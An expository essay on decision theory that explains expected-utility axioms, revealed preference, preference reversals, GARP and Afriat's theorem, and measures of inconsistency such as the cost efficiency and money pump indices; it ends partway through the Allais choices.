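# Deriving a consistent decision procedure from inconsistent human preferences

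## Preferences, consistency and decision procedures

Decision theory, which economists, philosophers and psychologists all study, is about how a person's beliefs and values bear on what they should choose. Its basic concept is preference, the judgement that one thing is more desirable, or more worth choosing, than another. People's preferences conflict. Someone may rank A above B on Monday and B above A on Tuesday, or rank A above B, B above C and C above A without noticing. This mostly does little harm in daily life, but it matters more when someone has to set policy on a rare catastrophe or on how many people will live in future centuries, where habit and experience offer almost no guidance.

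A decision procedure is a stated rule that takes a set of options and returns a choice or a ranking. To derive one from a person's preferences, an analyst records what the person prefers, looks for a short rule that agrees with most of the record, and then applies the rule where the person has no settled view. The rule is a much shorter summary of the record, and if the recorded preferences contradict each other, no consistent rule can agree with all of them.

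### Preference and choice

Most philosophers hold that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an act. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the state of mind and defining preference by choice alone. Economists have largely declined to adopt that definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but they kept the method. An observer notes what a person picks from various menus and infers a ranking, called the person's revealed preference. In the simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y if the person ever picks X from a menu that also contains Y.

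The method can go wrong even when the observer makes no mistake. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last piece of fruit in the bowl, an apple, or take nothing. She takes nothing out of politeness, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Using the simplest version of the method, the observer concludes that taking the apple is at least as good for her as taking nothing, because she takes it when the orange is there, and that taking nothing is at least as good as taking the apple, because she leaves it when it is the last piece. The observer therefore has to record Erna as indifferent between the two, although she isn't indifferent in either situation.

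A stated preference is what a person says they would choose or value. Sometimes it is the only evidence of what they prefer. For example, everyone who buys a lottery ticket has a preference about which prize it will win, but nobody can choose the prize, so the only way to learn that preference is to ask. A researcher can treat the answer as behaviour or as a report on the person's mind.

### The four axioms

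"Consistent" is too vague to base a rule on, so decision theorists replace it with conformity to a named set of axioms. The usual set has four. A ≽ B means that a person finds A at least as good as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, means A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. Indifference, A ~ B, means both A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

Completeness is the condition that the person can compare any two options:

For any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

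A commuter who can rank the bus against a taxi, or who finds them equally good, satisfies completeness for that pair. The condition is doubtful for very unlike options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. A person may be just as unable to rank the loss of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Such a person has an incomplete preference, which differs from indifference because they don't count the options as equally good either. Whether completeness fails also depends on what preference means. If preference is only choice, the axiom holds automatically wherever the person must pick something, but if it is judgement, the person may not have one. Many theorists therefore require only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without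 breaking the other axioms, a weaker condition due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

Transitivity is the condition that rankings carry over:

If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Under the axiom of transitivity, someone who prefers tiramisu to panna cotta, and panna cotta to cannoli, should prefer tiramisu to cannoli. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has cyclic preferences, which break the axiom. Indifference can also break it. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the rest with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste one grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but may still much prefer the first cup to the last. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that would leave a person with cyclic preferences poorer.

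The remaining axioms concern lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes come with known probabilities. Write {pA, (1−p)C} for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Continuity is the condition that some gamble between a better and a worse option matches whatever lies between them:

If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.

Many people object that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars. The same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing it carries some chance of death.

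Independence is the condition that a component common to two lotteries makes no difference to their ranking:

For any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C}.

Suppose a walker prefers tea to coffee, but the café ahead may be shut, leaving only water. The walker should then prefer "tea if the café is open, water if not" to "coffee if the café is open, water if not". This principle seems hard to deny in the abstract, but many people violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

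### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the axioms their importance. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries, and assume that only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter. The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, an assignment of a number to each outcome, such that the person always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

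EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes of lottery L and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities.

In outline, the proof assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Continuity implies that every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is defined as the chance of the best in that gamble. By independence, the person does not mind if each prize in a lottery is replaced with its matching gamble. These replacements turn the lottery into a single gamble between the best and the worst, in which the chance of the best is the original lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that a higher chance of the best is better, so ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces the person's ranking.

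In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The preferences determine everything about the utilities except the zero point and the size of the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If a function u represents the preferences by expected utility, any other function that does so has the form au + b, with a positive. So no outcome has an absolute utility, and the numbers can't be used to compare people. Two travellers can share all these preferences even if one loves Cardiff and the other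 only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

The proof does not establish whether anyone satisfies the axioms. Expected utility has well-known empirical failures as a description of how people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* surveys these failures and the alternative models that psychologists and economists have proposed. The theorem also does not show that people who satisfy the axioms calculate utilities, since a theorist constructs the utilities from their preferences.

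That point caused some confusion in the discussion under *Against utility functions*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong. The post objects that the theorem has hidden assumptions, including that an agent knows its probabilities and utilities to arbitrary precision and can compute them in time to act. A commenter replied, correctly, that the theorem doesn't assume this and that these are assumptions about an agent who decides by consulting an explicit utility function. The objection still applies to a decision procedure, because someone has to consult the rule with whatever probabilities and time they have. The theorem also covers only lotteries with given odds, whereas a mountaineer weighing a summit attempt against the weather has to supply the odds herself. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to such cases in 1954 by adding further axioms.

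### Describing the outcomes

The axioms apply to options under some description, and so far nothing restricts the description. The philosopher John Broome illustrated this in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) with the case of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. Each preference makes some sense, but together they form a cycle, H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, where H, R and M stand for home, Rome and mountaineering.

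The usual repair is to split "staying at home" into two outcomes, H_R (staying at home after turning down Rome) and H_M (staying at home after turning down the mountains). Maurice's preferences are then H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M, which is a ranking with no cycle.

This repair is too permissive, because it can remove any cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" makes his preferences transitive, like Maurice's. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter said that every supposed circular preference seemed to be a case of preferring A at one time and B at another, and reported asking for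 a real example without getting a satisfactory answer. If the objects of preference are entire histories of the world, it is hard to see what such an example could be.

Ten fruits allow 45 pairwise choices. If the description of each fruit includes the alternative ("an apple when a pear was on offer"), there are 90 outcomes, and each occurs in exactly one choice. No two recorded preferences share an outcome, so they cannot conflict, nor can they imply anything about a choice that is not already in the record. Everyone's choices then fit some utility function, so knowing that a particular person's choices do is useless for prediction or advice.

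Broome's own remedy was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, the theorist may distinguish outcomes freely, but the person must be indifferent between any two that do not differ in such a way. Either restriction permits Maurice's preferences if cowardice really does make staying at home worse, and rules out Herb's. Broome aimed the argument at the moderate Humean, who agrees with David Hume that no single preference is irrational and that only inconsistent sets of preferences are. Broome argued that the Humean can keep transitivity from becoming empty only by admitting that rationality forbids some particular preferences, which means giving up the position.

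This remedy faces serious objections. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice, if he stays in, will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. Whether this justifies splitting the outcome depends on whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse, which is close to what the test was supposed to settle. James Dreier thought Broome's restriction too strong and proposed asking Maurice instead whether he would prefer H_R to mountaineering. If he would, he does care about what he turned down, and his cycle is acceptable. But nobody can offer Maurice that choice, because "home after turning down Rome" is not available to someone whose alternative is mountaineering. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, adds that the answer is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a different pair may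 give someone the same cycle. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description that captures whatever matters to the person, and that judging the description needs a separate theory. Filipović would rather leave the outcomes unsplit and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains.

None of these proposals is fully satisfactory as an account of rationality, but a summary doesn't require a full account. It requires only a limited list of features, each applicable to many options and fixed before anyone looks for the rule. For example, "takes the last piece" explains why Erna left the apple and also has implications for the last pear and the last slice of cake, whereas "an apple when nothing else was on offer" explains only the apple. Requiring consistency rules out some patterns of choice only if the features are restricted in this way.

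### Three competing demands

A good summary should be consistent, stay close to the recorded preferences, and be simple enough to apply to cases outside the record. It is easy to satisfy any two of these requirements together.

Splitting outcomes without limit can make a decision procedure consistent and close to the original preferences, but the result is just a list of past choices under new names. A procedure can also be close and simple without being consistent, as in an example from Schumm in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. Three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. A shopper prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and finds each pair otherwise equally attractive. The rule "go by the colour where you see a difference" fits on one line and reproduces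 all three preferences exactly, but it can't choose among all three boxes because each loses to another.

The rule "always take the cheaper option" is simple and transitive, but it is an absurd account of what most people want. *Against utility functions* raised a concern about less obvious versions of this, in which people think they know their own utility function, draw bizarre conclusions from it about what everyone ought to do, and perhaps act on them. One reply was that having the wrong values is often worse than being irrational. That seems right for decision procedures too, since an inconsistent person who wants roughly the right things may do less damage than a perfectly consistent rule that leaves half of them out.

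A decision procedure derived from inconsistent preferences has to trade off consistency, simplicity and fit to the recorded preferences. Suppose the description of the options is fixed and the record contains the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Every transitive ranking then fails to reproduce at least one of the three preferences, and whatever it fails to reproduce is the loss. A finer description could reduce the loss, but only by making the rule longer and narrower, much as a curve can pass through every point on a graph and predict the next one badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory mentions a trade-off between fit and simplicity as one way to determine what a person's preferences are about. The axioms don't specify how much fit to give up for simplicity. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. An observer who understands table manners can treat "the last piece"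 as one feature, while an observer who doesn't would need a long list of separate menus.

### Large and unfamiliar decisions

People hardly ever need a summary of their preferences to buy groceries, because someone who buys the wrong coffee finds out by the next morning and buys another kind. Nobody has had that sort of feedback on choices about the size of future populations or the level of risk to civilisation, so there are almost no revealed preferences to consult. Stated preferences may be less reliable than they look. Some psychologists hold that people often construct an overall preference when asked for it, influenced by the context and wording, instead of reporting one they already had. If that happens with ordinary goods, it is likely to happen more with questions about a risk of one in a million against two in a million, or about a billion additional lives, where people have no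 earlier choices to remember. Completeness and continuity are also least secure for these decisions, because the options are so unlike one another and the worst outcomes are so bad.

A clear advantage of a rule is that its verdict cannot change with the wording if its list of features leaves out the frame (whatever in the presentation does not alter the options). The danger is that the rule is based on small, familiar choices but may be applied to much larger ones. If it gives slightly too much weight to the number of people affected, the error may never show in a choice about five people but can decide the outcome in a choice about five billion. Anyone trying to notice the mistake would have only an immediate reaction to compare with the rule's verdict.

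## Recording preferences and measuring how inconsistent they are

An analyst can record someone's preferences by asking which of two options they would take, asking what each option is worth to them, or watching what they buy. These methods often produce different rankings, and some of the differences are large and predictable. If people had settled preferences and reported them accurately, every method would give the same ranking.

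### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with almost the same average payout. Each pair had a safer bet, with a high probability of a modest win, and a long shot, with a lower probability of a much larger win. In one pair, the safer bet was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payout of $3.95. The long shot was a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payout of $3.94.

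In the first experiment, 173 male students saw pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, as if they owned it. No money changed hands. The students picked the safer bet about half the time but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. After picking the safer bet, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, but after picking the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time. Of the students, 127 (73%) made the first kind of reversal, which was the predicted one, every time they picked the safer bet, and 144 (83%) never made the opposite one.

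Answers like these form a cycle. Suppose a student picks the safer bet over the long shot, but would sell the safer bet for $4 and the long shot for $6. Then:

safer bet ≻ long shot ~ $6 ≻ $4 ~ safer bet

The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they picked, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). Choices of the safer bet that they later reversed had an average rating of 3.10, against 3.06 for those they stuck to. This suggests that the reversals didn't come from students finding the two bets equally good and picking one carelessly.

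The second experiment asked 66 students for the highest price they would pay for a bet, instead of the lowest price they would accept. Predicted reversals fell to 51% of choices of the safer bet, and the opposite reversals rose to 27% of choices of the long shot. Sellers had asked an average of $3.56 more than a long shot's average payout, whereas buyers bid slightly less than that payout. The two ways of asking for a price therefore gave different results, although the two experiments also used different bets.

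The third experiment was designed to rule out carelessness. Fourteen students made each choice three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets for money. To sell a bet, a student named a price and a roulette wheel determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student took the money; otherwise the student played the bet. Students did best by naming what the bet was worth to them, because a higher price risked turning down offers better than the bet and a lower price risked accepting worse ones. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet, and priced the safer bet higher in 11% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot. The sample was tiny, but the pattern was the same as in the earlier experiments.

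The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested this again in 1979, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, with controls that they thought might remove the effect. The effect persisted, and paying people according to their decisions made it stronger. James Cox and David Grether later studied incentives, repetition and feedback, both inside and outside markets, in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), and Collins and James (2015) credit them with making reversals less common. Repeated trading may therefore teach people to price bets more consistently.

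### Wording and repetition

A framing effect occurs when a change of wording changes the answer within a single task, whereas a reversal between choosing and pricing involves two different tasks. In the standard example, published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme.

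Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have answered differently had they read the other version. "200 will be saved" might also mean that at least 200 will be, in which case the two versions describe slightly different options. This is the problem of describing outcomes again, and an analyst has to decide what the options are before calling a difference in wording a frame.

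People also change their answers when asked the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependents and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs recurred in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to disguise the repetition. The larger of the two studies had 82 participants, and the analysis included the 52 who answered at least half of the questions. These 52 saw each recurring pair up to twenty times.

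Stability was the share of a person's answers to a recurring pair that matched the answer they gave more often. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who decided twenty answers by coin toss would score about 59% on average. On three pairs where almost everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, average stability was above 99%. On three contested pairs it was between 86% and 88%. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 25 years, had two elderly dependents and could work 10 hours a week after the transplant. The second would gain 20 years, had one dependent and could work 30 hours. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer on any recurring pair.

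Someone with a stability of 86% gives their usual answer 86% of the time, so they will contradict themselves in about 24% of cases if they answer the same question twice. Surveys that ask each question only once can't detect this. Boerstler and colleagues note that an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8–20% of people changed their answer about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

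Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one contested pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. A better explanation is that the choices were close. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, added up the weighted features for each patient, and found that people answered more consistently on contested pairs where the totals were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). This is slightly circular, since repeatedly changing an answer to a pair pushes the estimated totals for that pair together. But the recurring pairs made up only a small part of the answers, so this probably doesn't explain the whole result.

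In the same study, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session's answers and used it to predict the person's choice for each of 5.76 million pairs. With one type of model, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs on average. Models of different people agreed on about 73%, though those models used all of each person's sessions. Much of the disagreement within a person comes from fitting a rule to only 60 answers. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. Even so, a decision procedure based on one session's answers might give quite different advice from one based on another session's.

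### Constructed preferences

One explanation is that people construct many of their preferences when asked for them. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed a specific account of how this happens with bets.

Someone naming a price for a bet starts with the amount to be won, because it is already in dollars, and then adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The adjustment is usually too small, so people set high prices on long shots. When choosing between two bets, people have no such starting point, so they give more weight to other features.

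Their second experiment supports this account. Its 49 pairs of bets varied enough to separate the effects of the bets' features. The size of the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's correlated with how often people priced the long shot higher (0.55), but barely with which bet they chose (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses correlated strongly with which bet people chose (0.82) but had no comparable effect on prices. If a single underlying value determined both prices and choices, anything that made a bet more valuable should have affected both.

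The rival explanation is that people have stable preferences but report them with random error. The simplest kind of error would produce reversals in both directions, but in the first experiment one direction was far more common. Preferences that vary at random could also produce this imbalance, but only if they follow distributions that are hard to justify. Random error is a much more plausible explanation for the kidney answers, where people were mostly inconsistent when the choice was close.

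The claim that people construct preferences can also be exaggerated. If people made up every answer on the spot, they would not have given the same answer to the uncontested kidney questions more than 99% of the time. Some preferences are probably firm, while others depend heavily on how the question is asked. The second kind may include preferences about large quantities, where the values people state can change surprisingly little with the quantity.

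A useful record of preferences should include the wording of each question, the menu of options, the date and whether the person was choosing or naming a price, along with their answer. Some questions should be asked more than once so that an analyst can tell a firm preference from a passing one. Recording the wording and the type of task helps the analyst see when answers that look contradictory can be explained as predictable responses to different questions.

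### The generalised axiom of revealed preference

Economists can say exactly when a record of purchases is inconsistent, because prices show what else the person could have afforded. Suppose someone buys a bundle of goods xₜ at prices pₜ, spending pₜ·xₜ (each price times its quantity, added up). If another bundle xₛ would have cost no more at those prices (pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ), the purchase directly reveals xₜ to be at least as good as xₛ. If xₛ would have cost less, the purchase reveals xₜ to be strictly better, since the person could have bought xₛ and had money left over for something else.

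Transitivity links such comparisons into chains. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, usually shortened to GARP, is the following condition:

If the purchases reveal xₜ to be at least as good as xₛ, directly or through a chain, then no purchase directly reveals xₛ to be strictly better than xₜ.

When economists call a set of purchases consistent, they usually mean that it satisfies GARP. Unlike the four axioms behind expected utility, GARP involves no lotteries.

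The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all that utility maximisation requires of a finite set of purchases. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, set out the theorem and a short proof. If a record satisfies GARP, there is a utility function that gives each purchased bundle at least as high a utility as any bundle that was no more expensive at the time. If the record violates GARP, there is no such function, apart from trivial ones that allow a person to be indifferent to having more of everything. Both conditions are equivalent to the existence of numbers φₜ and λₜ, one pair for each purchase and with every λₜ positive, such that for all t and s:

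φₛ ≤ φₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

Here φₜ can be read as the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λₜ as the value of an extra unit of money at the time. Given these numbers, one can write down a utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest value, over all purchases t, of φₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)

To see why it works, consider any bundle x that costs no more than xₜ at prices pₜ. Since pₜ·(x − xₜ) is zero or negative, U(x) is at most φₜ. The inequalities imply that U(xₜ) is at least φₜ, so xₜ is at least as good as x.

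This makes the theorem unusually practical, since a computer can look for the numbers and build the function. But many other functions fit the same purchases. The function's numbers also mean less than those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, because they only rank bundles and don't measure how much better one is than another. Even a perfectly consistent record doesn't determine what the person would choose at prices they haven't faced.

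A small example shows how a record can fail the test. At prices (1, 2) a person buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second. At prices (2, 1) they buy 4 units of the first and 2 of the second. Each bundle costs 10 when they buy it:

1×2 + 2×4 = 10 and 2×4 + 1×2 = 10

At the same prices the other bundle would have cost only 8:

1×4 + 2×2 = 8 and 2×2 + 1×4 = 8

So each purchase reveals that the chosen bundle is strictly better than the other, which violates GARP. This person buys more of each good when it is expensive. The inequalities also have no solution if λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. They require φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − 2λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − 2λ₂, and adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is then impossible.

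### Three measures of inconsistency

A single inconsistency is enough to violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), and almost every real set of purchases contains one. Dean (2015), in *Testing for Rationality*, notes that classifying everyone as irrational on this basis would be uninteresting, so economists measure how badly a record fails. There are several measures, and which failures count as serious depends on the measure used.

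The most common is the critical cost efficiency index, which Afriat proposed in 1973. It relaxes the test by counting xₜ as revealed better than xₛ only if xₛ was cheaper by a sufficient margin. For a number e between 0 and 1, the comparison counts only if

pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ

The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the example, the rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10, so the comparisons contradict each other for any e above 0.8, and the index is 0.8. A consistent record has an index of 1. A violation is serious only if the person passed up large savings at every step of the cycle. If the saving at any step was small, the violation is minor, because a slight reduction in e removes that step and breaks the cycle.

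The Houtman–Maks index is the size of the largest set of choices that are consistent with each other. In the example it is one out of two, because dropping either purchase restores consistency. A violation is serious on this measure if removing it requires discarding many choices, regardless of how much money is involved. The index is hard to compute for large records, but it doesn't require prices, so it can be used for choices about anything. When someone answers a single question repeatedly, the share of answers in the largest consistent set is exactly the stability measure in the kidney study.

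The money pump index is the amount a trader could extract from the person's inconsistency, as a share of what the person spent. In the example, the trader sells the person (2, 4) for 10 in the first period and buys (4, 2) on the market for 8. In the second period the trader sells the person (4, 2) for 10 and buys back (2, 4) for 8. The trader ends with the same goods and 4 more in money, and the person has spent 20, so the index is 0.2. Unlike the cost efficiency index, the money pump index adds up the savings at every step of the cycle. In Dean's example, a person passes up savings of $1, $1 and $10 in a cycle. A trader could extract $12, while a measure based on the cheapest way to break the cycle would count only $1.

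Most records contain many overlapping cycles, and the original money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011, averages over them. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, show that this average can rise when a record becomes more consistent. In one of their examples, a slight change to a purchase removes several small violations and leaves the large ones, so the average sum extracted rises from 1.5 to 2. They prefer to calculate the most a trader could extract from the whole record without losing money in any period.

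Without the condition about not losing money, the measure would count some reasonable purchases as inconsistent. Suppose someone buys one unit each of two festive foods when both cost 1 per unit, and two units of each when both cost 2. They would have saved money by buying the larger bundle at the lower prices, and a trader could profit from this. But buying more food for a festival is reasonable, and the purchases satisfy GARP. The trader profits overall only by taking a loss in the first period, so Lanier and colleagues' restricted measure gives this person a score of zero.

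How much the choice of measure matters is clear from two imaginary shoppers, Alice and Bob, in Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. Each of them has two sets of preferences. With one set they spend 10% of their budget on the first good and 90% on the second, and with the other they do the reverse. Over ten periods Alice uses the first set nine times and the second only once, while Bob alternates. At the prices Echenique chose, both have a cost efficiency index of 0.8, the same as the person in the worked example. The other two measures can be calculated from their purchases:

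| Record | Cost efficiency index | Choices kept (Houtman–Maks) | Most a trader could extract, as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 20% |
| Alice | 0.8 | 9 of 10 | 6% |
| Bob | 0.8 | 5 of 10 | 30% |

The difference between Alice and Bob matters for deriving a decision procedure because one rule can reproduce nine of Alice's ten choices, but no single rule can reproduce more than half of Bob's. Two rules and an account of when he uses each would describe Bob better. Dean describes a related measure, the smallest number of separate rankings that together explain every choice.

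### High scores and weak tests

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman asked 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel to make 25 decisions about dividing money between two accounts. Only one account, chosen with equal probability, would pay out, and the exchange rate between the accounts varied from decision to decision. The average cost efficiency index was about 0.88, well above the typical score of simulated people who chose at random. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't establish that consistency makes people wealthier.

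The comparison with random choice is essential, because a high score may only mean that the test was weak. If someone's income doubles while prices stay the same, their purchases before and after cannot contradict each other. They couldn't have afforded the later bundle earlier, so the purchases can only reveal a preference for the later bundle. Records of ordinary shopping can be full of such comparisons, and an index of 1 on them would mean very little.

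Even the budgets in the worked example make a poor test. Suppose someone picks a point at random on each budget line. The first purchase would cost less than the second period's budget only if it contains fewer than 3⅓ units of the first good, which happens one time in three. The second purchase has the same chance of costing less than the first period's budget. A violation requires both, so it happens one time in nine, and a person choosing at random passes the test 89% of the time. An experiment needs many budget lines that cross one another to detect random choice reliably.

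Beating random choice doesn't guarantee that a person chooses sensibly either. Someone who always spends everything on the first good will get a perfect score on any set of budgets. Echenique also shows that random choice can be a misleading benchmark for the difficulty of a test. He gives two pairs of budgets that are equally hard for random choosers, because one pair is the other with the goods relabelled. A shopper who switches between two particular sets of preferences scores about 0.2 on the first pair and has no violations on the second.

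### Disputes about the cost efficiency index

Many studies describe a cost efficiency index of 0.8 as a person wasting 20% of their income. Echenique objects that money is wasted only if the person could have reached the same level of wellbeing for less, and that utility, the obvious measure of wellbeing, isn't available when no utility function fits the person's choices. Waste could instead be measured as what the person would have saved by buying the same bundles in a different order, but this doesn't always match the index. It does in the worked example, where the saving is 20%, but only because both steps of the cycle are the same size. In a similar example from Echenique, the rejected bundles would have cost 80% and 50% of the budget. The index is still 0.8, but buying the same bundles in the opposite order would have saved 35%.

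He also argues that the index can rank people in the wrong order. In another of his examples, a shopper again switches between two sets of preferences, and the index rises from about 0.42 to nearly 0.5 as the two sets become more different, so the shopper appears more rational as their preferences become less stable. The distance between two spending patterns may not be the right measure of irrationality, and Echenique concedes that it is arbitrary. The example of Alice and Bob is more convincing because it doesn't depend on that measure.

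The index can also equal 1 even when the choices violate the axioms, as Murphy and Banerjee (2014) point out in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*. Such cases made up most of the violations in three of the four studies they reviewed. The index misses a violation when one of the comparisons in a cycle is an exact tie. If the second purchase in the worked example were 3⅓ units of each good, it would cost 10 at either set of prices. The first purchase would then reveal (2, 4) to be at least as good as the new bundle, while the second would reveal (2, 4) to be strictly worse, since it would have cost 8. These choices violate GARP, but even the smallest reduction in e removes the tie and the contradiction, so the index is still 1. Researchers who want to know whether a person violated GARP at all should test for it directly.

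Polisson and Quah defend the index by stating its meaning more carefully. A score of 0.9 means that, under some utility function, the person could never have saved appreciably more than 10% on any one purchase while reaching the same utility. It also means that, under every well-behaved utility function, they could have saved almost 10% on at least one purchase. The score does not measure the share of total income wasted. This interpretation allows for the festive shopper, because the utility the person aims for can change from one purchase to the next. Echenique accepts this wording and recommends it to other researchers.

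*Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* (Dziewulski, 2018) offers a psychological reading instead. People can't tell two weights apart unless one is heavier by a sufficient proportion, and perhaps they can't tell two bundles apart unless one is sufficiently larger. Dziewulski proves that the index is the inverse of the smallest such proportion that would explain the choices. A score of 0.8 then describes someone with stable underlying preferences who reliably notices an improvement only when a bundle grows by at least 25%. This fits the close calls in the kidney study rather well, but it fits Bob badly because he has two different sets of preferences and can easily tell them apart. The index alone can't distinguish between difficulty noticing small differences and having more than one set of preferences.

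Polisson and Quah's reading is the most useful for deriving a decision procedure, because it describes how well a consistent rule can summarise the record. A score of 0.9 means that a consistent rule, given by a utility function, comes within about 10% of justifying every purchase. This is the rule most favourable to the person, so their actual inefficiency could be greater. Other utility functions may fit equally well, so a high score doesn't make this one the right rule.

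Judgements about kidneys, future generations or rare catastrophes don't have prices attached, so neither the cost efficiency index nor the money pump index applies to them directly. The Houtman–Maks index does, and so does the swaps index, a later measure based on how many better-ranked options a person passed over. Echenique recommends reporting several measures side by side, which seems wise because they give such different results for Alice and Bob. None of them identifies which choice to discard. In the worked example, the scores are the same whether the first or second purchase is dropped, although the resulting rules would differ.

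## Deciding which conflicting choices are mistakes

If one of two conflicting choices was a slip, a summary of the person's preferences should leave it out. If both were deliberate, the summary should perhaps keep both and give up the axiom they violate. The best-known dispute of this kind began at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Over lunch, Maurice Allais put two hypothetical choices to Leonard Savage, whose answers violated one of the axioms he had come to present.

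### The Allais choices

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, give the choices in dollars, as Savage later printed them. The first choice is between:

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000 and an 89% chance of nothing.
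- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 90% chance of nothing.

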